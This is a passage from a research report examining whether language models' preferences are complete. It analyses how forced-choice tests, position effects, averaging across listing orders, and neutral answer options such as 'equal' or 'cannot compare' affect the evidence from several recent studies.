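This makes it hard to interpret the rise in average confidence that Mazeika and colleagues found in larger models and described as emerging completeness. If the variance of agent (a)'s valuations fell from 2 to 0.5, its average confidence would rise from 83% to 94%, even though its preferences were already complete. If agent (b) replaced its coin with agent (c)'s rule, its average confidence would rise from 67% to 100%, but it would still have four gaps. The rise in larger models could mean that they have fewer gaps, but it could also mean that they are less noisy, find fewer options exactly equal, or break ties more consistently.

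Decisiveness becomes informative with an extra assumption about how the model breaks ties. If GPT-4o flipped a coin whenever it had no preference, then with 20 flips per pair, its average confidence on those pairs would be about 59%. Since its overall average was 90.3%, such pairs could make up at most about 24% of the sample. If it settled some of them by a fixed rule instead, this limit would not apply.

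To avoid this problem, researchers could require a clearer majority and say that x ≽ y only if the model chooses x at least 75% of the time. The proof would no longer apply, because a pair that splits 60 to 40 meets the condition in neither direction. But researchers using this definition would attribute to agent (a) two gaps it does not have, between Orchard and Harbour and between Orchard and Market, and would miss all four of agent (c)'s gaps.

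### Does a hidden gap matter?

Someone who wants to predict what a model will do might not care whether its preferences have a gap behind the tie-breaking rule. If the model always picks something, and always picks as though it were maximising a utility function, then that function predicts everything it does. On the definition in *The Shutdown Problem*, an agent prefers whatever it would reliably choose, so agent (c) counts as preferring Harbour to Orchard. The rule we called a tie-break would just be the way it works out its preferences.

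A result in Buchanan and Foster's paper seems to support this reply. Sampling the next token from a language model is mathematically equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) to the model's score for each token and picking the token with the highest total. A model that answers a one-token question therefore always acts as though it had noisy utilities.

However, those utilities belong to the tokens "A" and "B" in one prompt. The sampling procedure does not guarantee that Harbour has the same value when the alternative is Orchard as when it is Market, or when the question takes a different form. As Buchanan and Foster point out, the choices within one prompt are transitive by construction, so a meaningful test must check whether a single ranking fits the answers to separate prompts.

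The reply therefore depends on the word "always". Our description of agent (c) covers only what it does when it has to pick one of two flats. Suppose it already has the lease on Orchard and can move to Harbour for a small fee. An agent that values flats by their sum would pay if the fee were worth less to it than one point. Agent (c) has no preference between the two flats, so it has no reason to pay and might stay. But it might also apply the sum rule here and move, and we can't tell from its forced choices which it would do.

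Buchanan and Foster's own experiments show how far one such rule carries. Their portfolios differ on two scales, expected return and risk, much as the flats do. They fitted each model's choices with the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ is the standard deviation of the return, both in per cent, and β measures how strongly the model avoids risk. For the seven open-weight models, this formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in how strongly each model favoured one portfolio over another.

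The estimates of β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%. With Qwen's β, their utilities are about 4.6 and 8.8, so the riskier portfolio scores higher. With Ministral's, they are about 3.6 and 0.1, so the safer one does. The fits are good evidence that each model trades return against risk at a fairly steady rate. But agent (c) would also produce a steady rate, so the fits do not show whether the rate reflects the model's preferences or how it chooses when it has none.

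Buchanan and Foster then added a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either of the others. For an agent with fixed utilities and this kind of noise, the odds between the original two should not change. They measured any change with an index that equals 1 if the odds stay the same. Average scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. In a single comparison, a score of 0.920 means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and a score of 0.122 means they changed by a factor of about 15.

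According to Buchanan and Foster, the order of preference stayed relatively stable but its strength did not, so the instability affects the choice only when two options are close. If so, the fitted rule should still predict most clear choices after the menu changes. It is least reliable for close pairs, and if a model settles gaps by something like a coin flip, that is also where we would look for them. But a model with complete preferences could also be sensitive to how a menu looks, so the result is not evidence of gaps.

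Mazeika and colleagues tested a larger change of format. They asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, and checked whether it named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so just over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance with many paintings to choose from, so the utilities partly predict answers to open questions. Noise in the answers or errors in the fit might explain some of the mismatches, which made up more than a third of cases.

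The behavioural reply is right about further forced choices of the same kind. Zhou and Ackerman's fits predicted about 94% of the choices they had set aside, and predicting such choices does not require knowing whether the models' preferences have gaps. The reply would also be right about an agent that followed its rule in every situation, including when it could decline to choose or pay to swap, because the gaps would never affect its behaviour. To find out in which situations actual models follow their rule, we need to ask them other kinds of question.

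Researchers can improve one option slightly, offer larger menus, or permit neutral answers, as Mahajan and colleagues do. None of these tests is sure to distinguish all four agents. Improving one option slightly while still forcing an answer would expose agent (b) but not agent (c), which picks Orchard over Market and then switches to Harbour, as an agent with complete preferences might.

### Can an optimiser have gaps?

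We could also look at how a system was designed, rather than at its choices. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot find two options incommensurable, meaning neither equal nor one better than the other. In this report's terms, such agents cannot have preferential gaps.

Wang considers the two standard ways of building a system that pursues several objectives. The first is to combine the objectives into a single score and maximise it. The planning software in a self-driving car, for example, may choose the path that minimises a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Every path gets a number, so any two paths are either ranked or tied.

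The second approach lists the options that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on one. Wang argues that this does not identify gaps either. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on the list, because each is better in some respect, but nobody finds the choice between them hard. Two options on the list may also be exactly equal, and the list does not distinguish either case from a gap.

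This claim is correct almost by definition for a system that only maximises a single score. But agent (c) shows that we cannot apply it to a system just because the system's choices maximise a score. Agent (c) first checks whether one flat is at least as good as the other on both scales and better on one. It adds the scores only if neither flat passes, and it could record the pair as unranked before adding them. Deleting the first step would remove the gaps in its preferences without changing any forced choice.

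Engineers tune a self-driving car's weights until the car performs well in test scenarios, and according to Wang nobody claims that these weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. The engineers may well have a gap between a slightly safer path and a slightly faster one, and use the weights because the car has to take some path. The software contains only the weighted sum, so Wang would be right to say that the car has no gap. But someone watching the car drive could not tell whether its software used only a weighted sum or first compared the objectives separately.

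Wang also sketches a system that could have gaps in its preferences. It applies the unanimity rule to several scoring functions with slightly different weights. Suppose there are two functions, one that weights location at 60% and space at 40%, and another that reverses those weights.

| Flat | 60% location, 40% space | 40% location, 60% space | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
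| Orchard | 4.4 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Market | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Park | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The functions rank Harbour and Orchard in different orders, and they also do so for Orchard and Market, which is slightly worse than Harbour, so the system has a gap in both pairs. Every function ranks Harbour above Park, even though Park has more space. This answers Wang's point about the piece of cake, because a small advantage on one scale no longer prevents a preference.

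If such a system had to choose anyway, it could use the average of the two scores, which is half the sum of location and space. It would then give the same six answers as agent (c) and as an optimiser with no gaps in its preferences.

Wang doubts that the argument about optimisers applies directly to language models, because they predict the next token and do not optimise over real-world options. Developers do often train them to maximise a single reward, and Wang notes that this builds the trade-offs between objectives into training. But a model trained this way need not compute that reward, or any other single score, when it answers a question. How developers train language models therefore does not settle whether their preferences are complete.

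Wang concludes that choice behaviour alone cannot clearly distinguish a gap from equality or uncertainty. This is true of forced choices between pairs, but Eliaz and Ok (2006) dispute the general claim in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*. They weaken the standard consistency axiom for choices and show that an observer can tell where a person is indifferent and where she is undecided, provided her choices satisfy the new theory. The observer also has to see other choices, such as those from larger menus, because a single pick from each pair always gives a complete relation.

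## How position effects and averaging shape the result

A position effect occurs when the order or labelling of two options changes a model's answer. Mazeika and colleagues correct for it by asking about each pair in both orders and combining the answers. Very different kinds of behaviour can produce similar combined figures.

### A model that always answers "A"

Suppose a model answers "A" to every question. Researchers ask it ten times to choose between a kayak (Option A) and a horse (Option B), and ten times with the two swapped.

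| Listing order | Answers | Counted for the kayak | Counted for the horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak first | "A" ten times | 10 | 0 |
| Horse first | "A" ten times | 0 | 10 |
| Both orders | "A" twenty times | 10 | 10 |

The language model chooses the kayak 50% of the time. Every other pair gives the same result, including an asteroid impact against $500,000, so the Thurstonian model assigns all 500 outcomes the same mean. The language model therefore looks exactly indifferent between all of them, even though its answers never depended on what the options were.

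The splits are too even for a coin, which would have an average confidence of about 59%. This model scores exactly 50%.

When results are averaged over both orders, a position effect makes a preference look weaker than it is. We can measure both in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of choosing each option. Suppose a model prefers a kayak to another option by 1 unit, so that it would choose the kayak 73% of the time if position had no effect. If coming first adds 3 units, the kayak has log-odds of 4 when it comes first and −2 when it comes second. The model then chooses it 98% and 12% of the time, which averages to 55%.

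Buchanan and Foster avoid this distortion by averaging the log-odds instead of the frequencies. In the example, the average of 4 and −2 is 1, which recovers the 73%. Their method assumes that coming first adds the same amount to an option's log-odds whichever option it is. It works best with direct access to the model's probabilities, because ten sampled answers would usually all favour the kayak when it came first, and the log-odds of 10 to 0 are infinite.

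### Does the same letter twice mean indifference?

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues describe position effects as "a learned strategy to represent indifference". They argue that a model with no preference still has to give a letter, so it might always give the same one. Averaging over both orders then gives an even split, which is how a Thurstonian model represents indifference. They found that position effects become rarer in larger models but do not disappear. On pairs that the models did not decide consistently, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

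They support this by reporting that, across a wide range of models, fitted utilities predicted held-out choices much better when they averaged over both orders. They also asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and various sums of money. It consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, but at $3,000 it answered "A" whichever option came first.

The better fit is a good reason to average, but it does not show that the models are indifferent. The Thurstonian formula has no term for position, so cancelling a position effect should improve the fit whatever causes the effect.

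The car example shows that GPT-4o responds to large differences in value. An agent that always prefers more money can be exactly indifferent between a given car and only one sum, and it would be a coincidence if that sum were $3,000. It is more likely that GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders over a range of sums. A preferential gap could produce such a range, but so could complete preferences. For example, the car might be worth $3,200 to the model, and the position effect might outweigh the $200 difference between that value and $3,000. The three sums are too far apart for us to distinguish these explanations.

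Buchanan and Foster provide better support for the appendix. They offered models a choice between two identical portfolios, where an agent can't prefer one to the other or have a preferential gap between them. Seven of the twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, gave one answer letter more than 99% of the probability on average. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at about 58 to 42. Many models therefore answer by position when the options are equal.

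It does not follow that the options are equal whenever a model answers by position. Buchanan and Foster also counted how often seven open-weight models chose the same position in both orders, with 1,260 comparisons of each type:

| Type of pair | Same position in both orders | Average strength of leaning (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and less risk | 0% | 6.1 |
| One has a higher return but more risk | 14% | 4.2 |
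| Equal fitted utility | 42% | 1.8 |

The portfolios' positions decided more answers when the models leaned less strongly towards either one. Weak preferences could produce this pattern, but so could preferential gaps, because they would arise only where one portfolio has the higher return and the other has the lower risk. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could compare close trade-offs with pairs in which one portfolio is better on both return and risk by an equally small amount.

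A model may also answer by position because the test conditions keep it from considering the options properly. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, presenting each dilemma 20 times in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so averaging the two orders gives exactly 50% for each side. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped places, choosing the same side 93% of the time.

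Won and colleagues call a dilemma "position-locked" if the letter the model picks more often stays the same when the options are swapped. Choosing letters by coin flip would produce this result on about 34% of dilemmas. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas and Opus on 11, both more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on 9, which could be chance.

They then changed how they ran the models. Opus was locked on 61% of dilemmas through Anthropic's subscription command-line client, on 39% through the programming interface, and on 22% with reasoning switched on. DeepSeek's locked share fell from 100% to 22% with reasoning switched on, and its score on a decisiveness index that runs from 0 for even splits to 1 for unanimity rose from 0.06 to 0.63.

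DeepSeek's even splits were therefore poor evidence that it would be indifferent in other conditions. But they do not show that it had a hidden preference all along, because reasoning could also create a preference or fill a gap in the model's preferences. Won and colleagues also do not treat the answers given after reasoning as the model's true values.

Reasoning does not reliably remove position effects. When Buchanan and Foster let four smaller models reason before choosing, the estimated position effect grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 log-odds units, and for Qwen 3 8B it changed from 0.30 in favour of the first option to 1.14 in favour of the second.

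A position-driven answer alone is not evidence of indifference or of a gap in preferences. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of locked items, meaning pairs that always get the same letter, next to any measure of decisiveness. A locked pair counts as 50% in the average confidence, so GPT-4o's overall average of 90.3% in Mazeika and colleagues' study means that at most 19% of the sampled pairs were locked.

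### Five models judge moral violations

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two acts was morally worse, and analysed the results separately for the two orders in which the acts could be listed. Each act violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. These come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people treat as moral concerns.

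Wasson and colleagues used six groups of acts, from the most severe violations to the least. Each group had one act for each of seven principles, which gives 21 pairs. They presented each group in two orders, making 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" from the model's first token, so their figures contain no sampling error.

They tested each set against three models of transitive choice:

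- **The weak utility model** requires a single ranking of the seven acts. In every pair, the language model must pick the higher-ranked act with a probability of at least 50%.
- **The high certainty model** raises this threshold to 90%.
- **The general random utility model** allows several rankings. For each answer, the language model behaves as if it drew one of them at random and followed it.

A set of choices can fit a mixture of rankings without fitting the weak model. Suppose we settle each question by asking one of the three directors from the earlier example, picked at random. We get x over y, y over z and z over x, each two-thirds of the time. These choices fit a mixture of three rankings, but the majority choices form a cycle, so they don't fit the weak model. Choices can also fit the weak model without fitting a mixture. If a language model always picks x over y and y over z, but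 picks x over z only half the time, its choices fit the weak model with the ranking x, y, z. They don't fit a mixture, because every ranking in it would have to put x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z.

| Model | Weak (of 12) | High certainty (of 12) | Mixture (of 12) | Same ranking or violations in both orders (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
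| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

Even the weak test is hard to pass, because a set fails if any of its 35 groups of three acts contains a cycle. Only 0.24% of possible answer patterns would pass. According to Wasson and colleagues' detailed results, the 24 failed sets contain 39 cycles, which is 1.9% of the groups of three across all 60 sets, compared with 25% for coin flips. The models' choices were therefore mostly transitive within one listing order.

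The choices were much less stable between orders. Swapping the order of the acts changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. Some of these changes were small, such as two neighbouring principles trading places. But only two cases, both from GPT-5.2, had the same complete ranking in both orders. The other two stable cases had the same cycle in both.

The models differed widely on the fourth group of acts. Four of them passed the weak test in both orders, so we can compare their rankings and count the pairs in which a model favoured the same position twice. GPT-5.2 did so in none of the 21 pairs, DeepSeek in 3, Gemini in 17 and Grok in 18. One pair compares a woman who swerves her car to run over a squirrel with a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team. Grok and Gemini changed their judgment of which act was worse when the order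 was reversed. People rated running over the squirrel 3.2 and sponsoring the bake sale 1.9 on a five-point scale of wrongness, so it would be odd to conclude that the two models consider the acts equally wrong or hard to compare.

Choices can follow position this closely and still be transitive, as agent (d)'s were when the flats were always listed alphabetically. Analysing each order separately can therefore make a position effect look like a preference.

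### How averaging creates an order

Averaging removes this problem but can create a ranking that neither order contains. Suppose a model chooses between a kayak, a horse and $10 with the following frequencies:

| Pair | First order | Swapped order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak over horse | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Horse over $10 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Kayak over $10 | 40% | 80% | 60% |

In the first order, the kayak beats the horse, the horse beats the $10, and the $10 beats the kayak. Swapping the order reverses this cycle. The averages contain no cycle and rank the kayak first, the horse second and the $10 last.

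If the first order lists the $10 before the kayak, the option listed first wins all six comparisons. The averaged ranking predicts only three of the six winners, no better than chance, but it still contains some information. The kayak wins 90% of the time when it is listed before the horse, while the horse wins only 70% of the time when it is listed before the kayak, so the average win rate is slightly higher for the kayak even though position decides each winner.

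Averaging can also turn consistent rankings into a cycle. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, x beats y 90% of the time, y beats z 60% of the time and x beats z 90% of the time in one set, which gives the ranking x, y, z. In another set, the same frequencies are 20%, 90% and 0%, which gives the ranking y, z, x. The averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, so overall x beats y, y beats z and z beats x more often than not.

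When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models, all except Llama 4, passed both the weak test and the mixture test. No model passed the high certainty test. The four passing models had nearly identical averaged rankings, with physical care first and loyalty last. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from separate sets. In the detailed results, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as the one it gave in both orders of the fourth group, although Wasson and colleagues write that it matched none.

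They call this an aggregation artefact and describe the averaged structure as illusory. The success on the mixture test is partly arithmetic. An average of mixtures is itself a mixture, so averaging can make choices fit this model but can't make them stop fitting it. Averaging conflicting answers also moves frequencies towards 50%, and with three options, any frequencies between one-third and two-thirds fit some mixture. This may help explain why Chawla and colleagues, who combined answers from both orders and several wordings, had more success with mixtures.

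The word "illusory" seems too strong for the rankings, because four models would be unlikely to arrive at nearly the same order by accident. The rankings probably reflect how bad the particular acts were, rather than an ordering of moral principles. Averaged over the six groups, people's ratings of wrongness put physical care first, followed by sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority and loyalty. The averaged rankings of GPT-5.2 and Gemini are the same except that emotional care and liberty are swapped.

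The result also applies only indirectly to Mazeika and colleagues' method, because Wasson and colleagues averaged over different acts as well as different orders, whereas Mazeika and colleagues combine two orders of the same pair. If the model chose one option 90% of the time on average across the two orders, it must have chosen that option at least 80% of the time in each, so averaging cannot have created the preference. This is less certain for pairs nearer 50%. Mazeika and colleagues could check how far their low rate of cycles depends on averaging by computing the rate for each order separately.

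Wasson and colleagues also tested only moral judgements. They needed the probabilities of the first token, so they switched off reasoning in every model and left out Claude, which does not provide them. The most important limit for completeness is that the probabilities of "1" and "2" add up to 1 for every pair, so the short proof in the previous section applies. Their tests can therefore show that a model lacks a stable ranking, but not that it has left a pair unranked.

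### Other effects of wording and order

Changes in wording can affect more than choices between nearly equal options. When Buchanan and Foster put the same information in a compact table, their estimate of Ministral 3 8B's risk aversion fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. In the earlier example of two portfolios, this would change the model's choice from the safer one to the riskier one. Mazeika and colleagues found high correlations between wordings, but these do not rule out such changes in the rate at which a model trades one good for another.

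Questionnaires have a similar problem. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a range of personality and risk-preference tests and concluded that response bias, not a trait, drove the answers. A test's apparent reliability depended almost entirely on the share of its items where the trait and the bias would push the answer in opposite directions. For example, a model that agrees with every statement will look consistently extraverted if every statement describes an extravert.

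Averaging over both orders can also distort comparisons if position matters more for some options than for others. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), position decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices involving product descriptions it had written, but only 26% of its choices involving other models' descriptions. Llama chose its own descriptions 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time when its choice did not depend on order. In the raw averages, it seemed to like its own writing about 20 percentage points less than other models' writing, but this difference nearly vanished among choices that did not depend on order.

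Randomising the order of the options does not remove a preference for a letter. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports a bias towards "A" across 43 models that persisted after the order was randomised. In Mazeika and colleagues' questions, Option A always comes first, so swapping the outcomes cancels both the bias towards a letter and the bias towards a position, but cannot show which one affected the answers. Chawla and colleagues used both orders and also randomised the labels.

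*CCD-Bench* (2025), in contrast, reported negligible position effects when it asked 17 models to choose among ten responses to each of 2,182 cultural dilemmas. But its analysis pools all 17 models. If some favour early options and others favour late ones, much as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured different letters, these biases could cancel out in the total.

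## What happens when models may answer "equal", "it depends" or not choose

A forced choice makes the model name one of two options, even when researchers cancel out position effects. To look for gaps in the model's preferences more directly, researchers ask about the same pairs twice, once as a forced choice and once with neutral answers such as "equal" or "it depends" allowed.

The second round needs at least two neutral answers, "equal" for indifference and "cannot compare" for a preferential gap, because only a gap makes preferences incomplete. A single answer such as "no preference" would cover both, so we would learn little about completeness from the results.

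Comparing the two rounds pair by pair is more informative than looking at either alone:

| Forced choice | With neutral answers | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Picks x nearly every time | Picks x | Prefers x |
| Splits about evenly | "Equal" | Indifferent |
| Splits about evenly | "Cannot compare" | Has a gap and settles it by something like a coin flip |
| Picks x nearly every time | "Cannot compare" | Has a gap and settles it by a fixed rule |

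The last row fits agent (c), which has gaps between flats that forced choices could not reveal. It might answer "cannot compare" for four of the six pairs, but it could also apply its rule here and name a flat. The method's main weakness is that all four readings assume the model reports its preferences accurately.

### 24 models and 16 values

Mahajan and colleagues gave 24 models both kinds of question about 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity. An earlier study had compiled the list from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI published for their models. The researchers measured how each model ranked the values in the abstract and, separately, in concrete situations, to see whether the two rankings matched.

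For the abstract ranking, the researchers asked about every pair of values in both orders and in five wordings, such as "When these two values are in tension, which should generally take priority?" For the contextual ranking, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which the model plays an AI system, such as one that monitors a clinical trial, and has to pick one of two actions. Each action supports some of the values, and picking it counts as a win for those values and a loss for the values that the other action supports. The researchers then converted these wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system that chess organisations use to rank players.

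In the version with neutral answers, the model could pick either side, say the two were equal, or choose a fourth answer along the lines of "it depends / I cannot decide". In the abstract comparisons between two values, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across the 24 models. The models differed more in the dilemmas. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly still picked an action, while the 8B variants of Mistral 3 gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma. The models also differed in which neutral answer they gave. Qwen 3 8B mostly chose "it depends", whereas Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time.

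The high rates are good evidence that forced choices can hide a great deal of reluctance to choose. They are much weaker evidence of preferential gaps, partly because a single answer option covers both "it depends" and "I cannot decide". Someone can rank every meal and still say "it depends" when asked whether salt matters more than sweetness. Similarly, an agent could rank every pair of concrete outcomes without holding that privacy generally matters more than truthfulness. Its preferences would still be complete, because completeness concerns the options an agent chooses between, not abstract values.

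The dilemmas come closer, because their options are actions. But a model might still answer "it depends" because the dilemma leaves out a fact that would decide the choice. Mahajan and colleagues also swapped the two values but always listed the neutral answers third and fourth, so a model that tends to pick the last letter would look undecided.

### Why the correlation rose and then collapsed

Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation depended heavily on where they allowed neutral answers.

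| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Both changes occurred because the researchers dropped all neutral answers before computing the rankings. They did this because keeping those answers would have produced too many ties. In the abstract questions, a value's rank depends on the share of its remaining comparisons that it wins.

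Suppose a model compares truthfulness with the 15 other values. It clearly prefers truthfulness to four of them and clearly prefers one of them to truthfulness, and the other ten are close calls. Creativity has one clear win, four clear losses and ten close calls. If the model may decline the close calls, truthfulness wins 80% of the remaining comparisons and creativity wins 20%. If it has to answer them, and truthfulness wins three of its ten while creativity wins seven, their win rates become 47% and 53%, which reverses their order. The model's clear priorities may still decide many of the dilemmas, so the ranking without close calls matches them better.

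Applying the same rule to the dilemmas as well makes the ranking unreliable. A model that gives neutral answers to 98% of 3,000 dilemmas leaves only 60 from which to rank 16 values, so the resulting order is mostly due to chance. Two unrelated rankings of 16 items have a correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5 in 95% of cases. Correlations near zero, or somewhat below it, are therefore expected from so little data and do not show that the models' priorities in the dilemmas conflict with their abstract ones. Mahajan and colleagues also call the correlation unreliable in this condition. The original correlation of 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B is hard to distinguish from zero because it falls within the same range, while 0.7 falls outside it.

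The rise in the middle condition suggests that the neutral answers are not arbitrary. If a model declined at random, the remaining comparisons would contain the same mixture of clear and close cases as before, and dropping the others should not raise the correlation. The models seem to decline more often where their forced answers predict their behaviour elsewhere least well. This would be true whether those pairs were exactly equal, nearly equal or unranked, and we cannot tell which from the correlations because the researchers dropped "equal" and "it depends" alike.

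Mahajan and colleagues also had scores for 16 of the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. More capable models had better-matching rankings when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (rank correlation 0.58), but not in the other two conditions. This finding is tentative because the sample is small and the linear correlation, 0.42, was not statistically significant.

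The researchers then put each model's abstract ranking in its system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) and told the model to always follow the higher-ranked value in a dilemma. This rarely brought the choices closer to the ranking, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away. The ranking is therefore at best a partial summary of how a model decides.

### A ranking that survived

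In another experiment, neutral answers hardly changed the models' rankings of sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, organisation or other entity. The tables disagreed about one fact, such as the person's nationality, and the model had to say which version was right. One table might come from a government registry and the other from a social-media user.

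The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed a model's answer. If a model gives one nationality a probability of 50% without sources and 70% when a government agency is named as its source, the shift is 20 percentage points in favour of the government. Across 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables, every model ranked the four types of source transitively. Overall, governments came first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social-media users.

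They then added the answer "Can't be answered" and varied the order of the tables and answers. The following table shows the average probability that the models gave to this new answer.

| Model | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 59.4% | 45.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 46.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.9% | 41.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 29.8% | 40.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.0% | 9.5% |
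| The other eight models | 0.2% to 9.1% | 0.2% to 12.1% |

All 13 rankings remained transitive, and 11 models kept the same ranking as in the forced version. Coin flips would produce a transitive ranking of four items 37.5% of the time, so 13 out of 13 is unlikely to be luck, even though related models may well behave alike.

The contrast with the dilemmas is partly due to method. Schuster and colleagues ranked four items instead of 16, and they worked with probabilities, so they did not have to discard any data. Even when Qwen 2.5 14B put more than half its probability on not answering, the sources still shifted the remaining probability. A model can therefore decline often and still lean in a consistent direction when it does choose.

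This is not good evidence of complete preferences, because the experiment tests which source models believe, not which outcome they prefer. In the column without sources, the two tables are equally plausible and the model has nothing else to go on, so "Can't be answered" is the right response. Yet nine of the 13 models put at least 80% of their probability on one of the two facts. For models like these, the absence of neutral answers reflects a habit of answering, which might extend to options they have not ranked.

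### Can we trust a neutral answer?

Models also rarely gave neutral answers in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025). The paper asked them which of two patients, described by age, drinking habits and number of dependents, should receive a kidney, and let them flip a coin instead of choosing. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin flip most often, but still much less than people did when earlier researchers asked them the same kind of question. People chose it fairly evenly across the scenarios.

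The researchers then replaced the coin flip with other answers, including "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". Models still rarely chose these answers, though how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did depended on the wording. The wording may arbitrarily influence how often they decline, but the answers also differ in meaning. A model that finds two patients hard to compare may not find them similar.

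Developers can train a model to give neutral answers. In a further experiment, Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had sometimes chosen the coin flip. None of the models chose it before this training, but all did so in a substantial share of cases afterwards. However, they did not learn to choose it in the same cases as people. Over 60% of their coin flips came where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the prompts described the patients but not the person deciding. A few thousand examples were enough to change how often the models declined to choose, so a high or low rate in any model may reflect its training data more than how it compares the options.

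We need questions with known answers to test whether models use neutral answers accurately. Hosseini and colleagues' experiment included some, and four models usually imposed an order on bundles that a person's preferences left unranked. The models made different mistakes when the researchers gave them a list of separate comparisons. If we know only that someone prefers tea to coffee and juice to water, we can't infer how she ranks tea and juice. If we also know that she prefers coffee to juice, then she prefers tea to juice by transitivity.

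Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave an answer when the comparisons left the order of two items open. Sometimes they used a makeshift rule, such as counting how many other items each of the two beats, and sometimes they rejected the question as badly specified. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B stopped searching too early and called two items incomparable even though a chain of comparisons linked them. They got more of the open cases right, but only because they were more willing to call any pair incomparable.

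Hosseini and colleagues also offered "there is not enough information to decide" as one of several listed answers. This helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise more of the cases where the given comparisons left the answer open, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet began to choose it even when they settled the answer. Letting the models write and run code removed their errors on long lists of preferences when the answer was determined. It did not help with bundles, where the models got every open comparison wrong because they wrote their usual assumption into the program.

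These experiments measure how well models reason about gaps in someone else's preferences. They don't show whether the models have gaps themselves, because a person could pass or fail such a test regardless of how many gaps their own preferences have. The experiments still matter for method, because if a model misuses "not enough information" when we can check the answer, we have little reason to rely on that response when the question is about the model's own preferences. Researchers could first give each model questions with known answers, then use its error rate to interpret its later neutral answers.

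### How economists check the answers

Experiments on people face the same difficulty, and economists have developed checks that would also work on models. Nielsen and Rigotti asked 639 people to compare pairs of gambles in two rounds of 50 questions. In one round, people could rank either gamble higher, rank both "exactly the same", or say they did not know how they ranked them. In the other, they had to pick one.

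People had a reason to answer the first round carefully, because inventing a preference could leave them with a gamble they did not want. The researchers told them that an algorithm would learn from their answers and then choose a gamble for them in a question they would never see. The algorithm would use reports of preference and of equality, but ignore any question they answered with "I don't know".

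The researchers then checked whether people used the two neutral answers differently:

- When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% called the two equal and fewer than 1% said they did not know.
- Another 200 people compared gambles with some of the payments hidden. When the same unknown payment appeared in both gambles and everything else was equal, 93% called them equal. When the hidden payments could differ, 36% said they did not know and 51% called the gambles equal.
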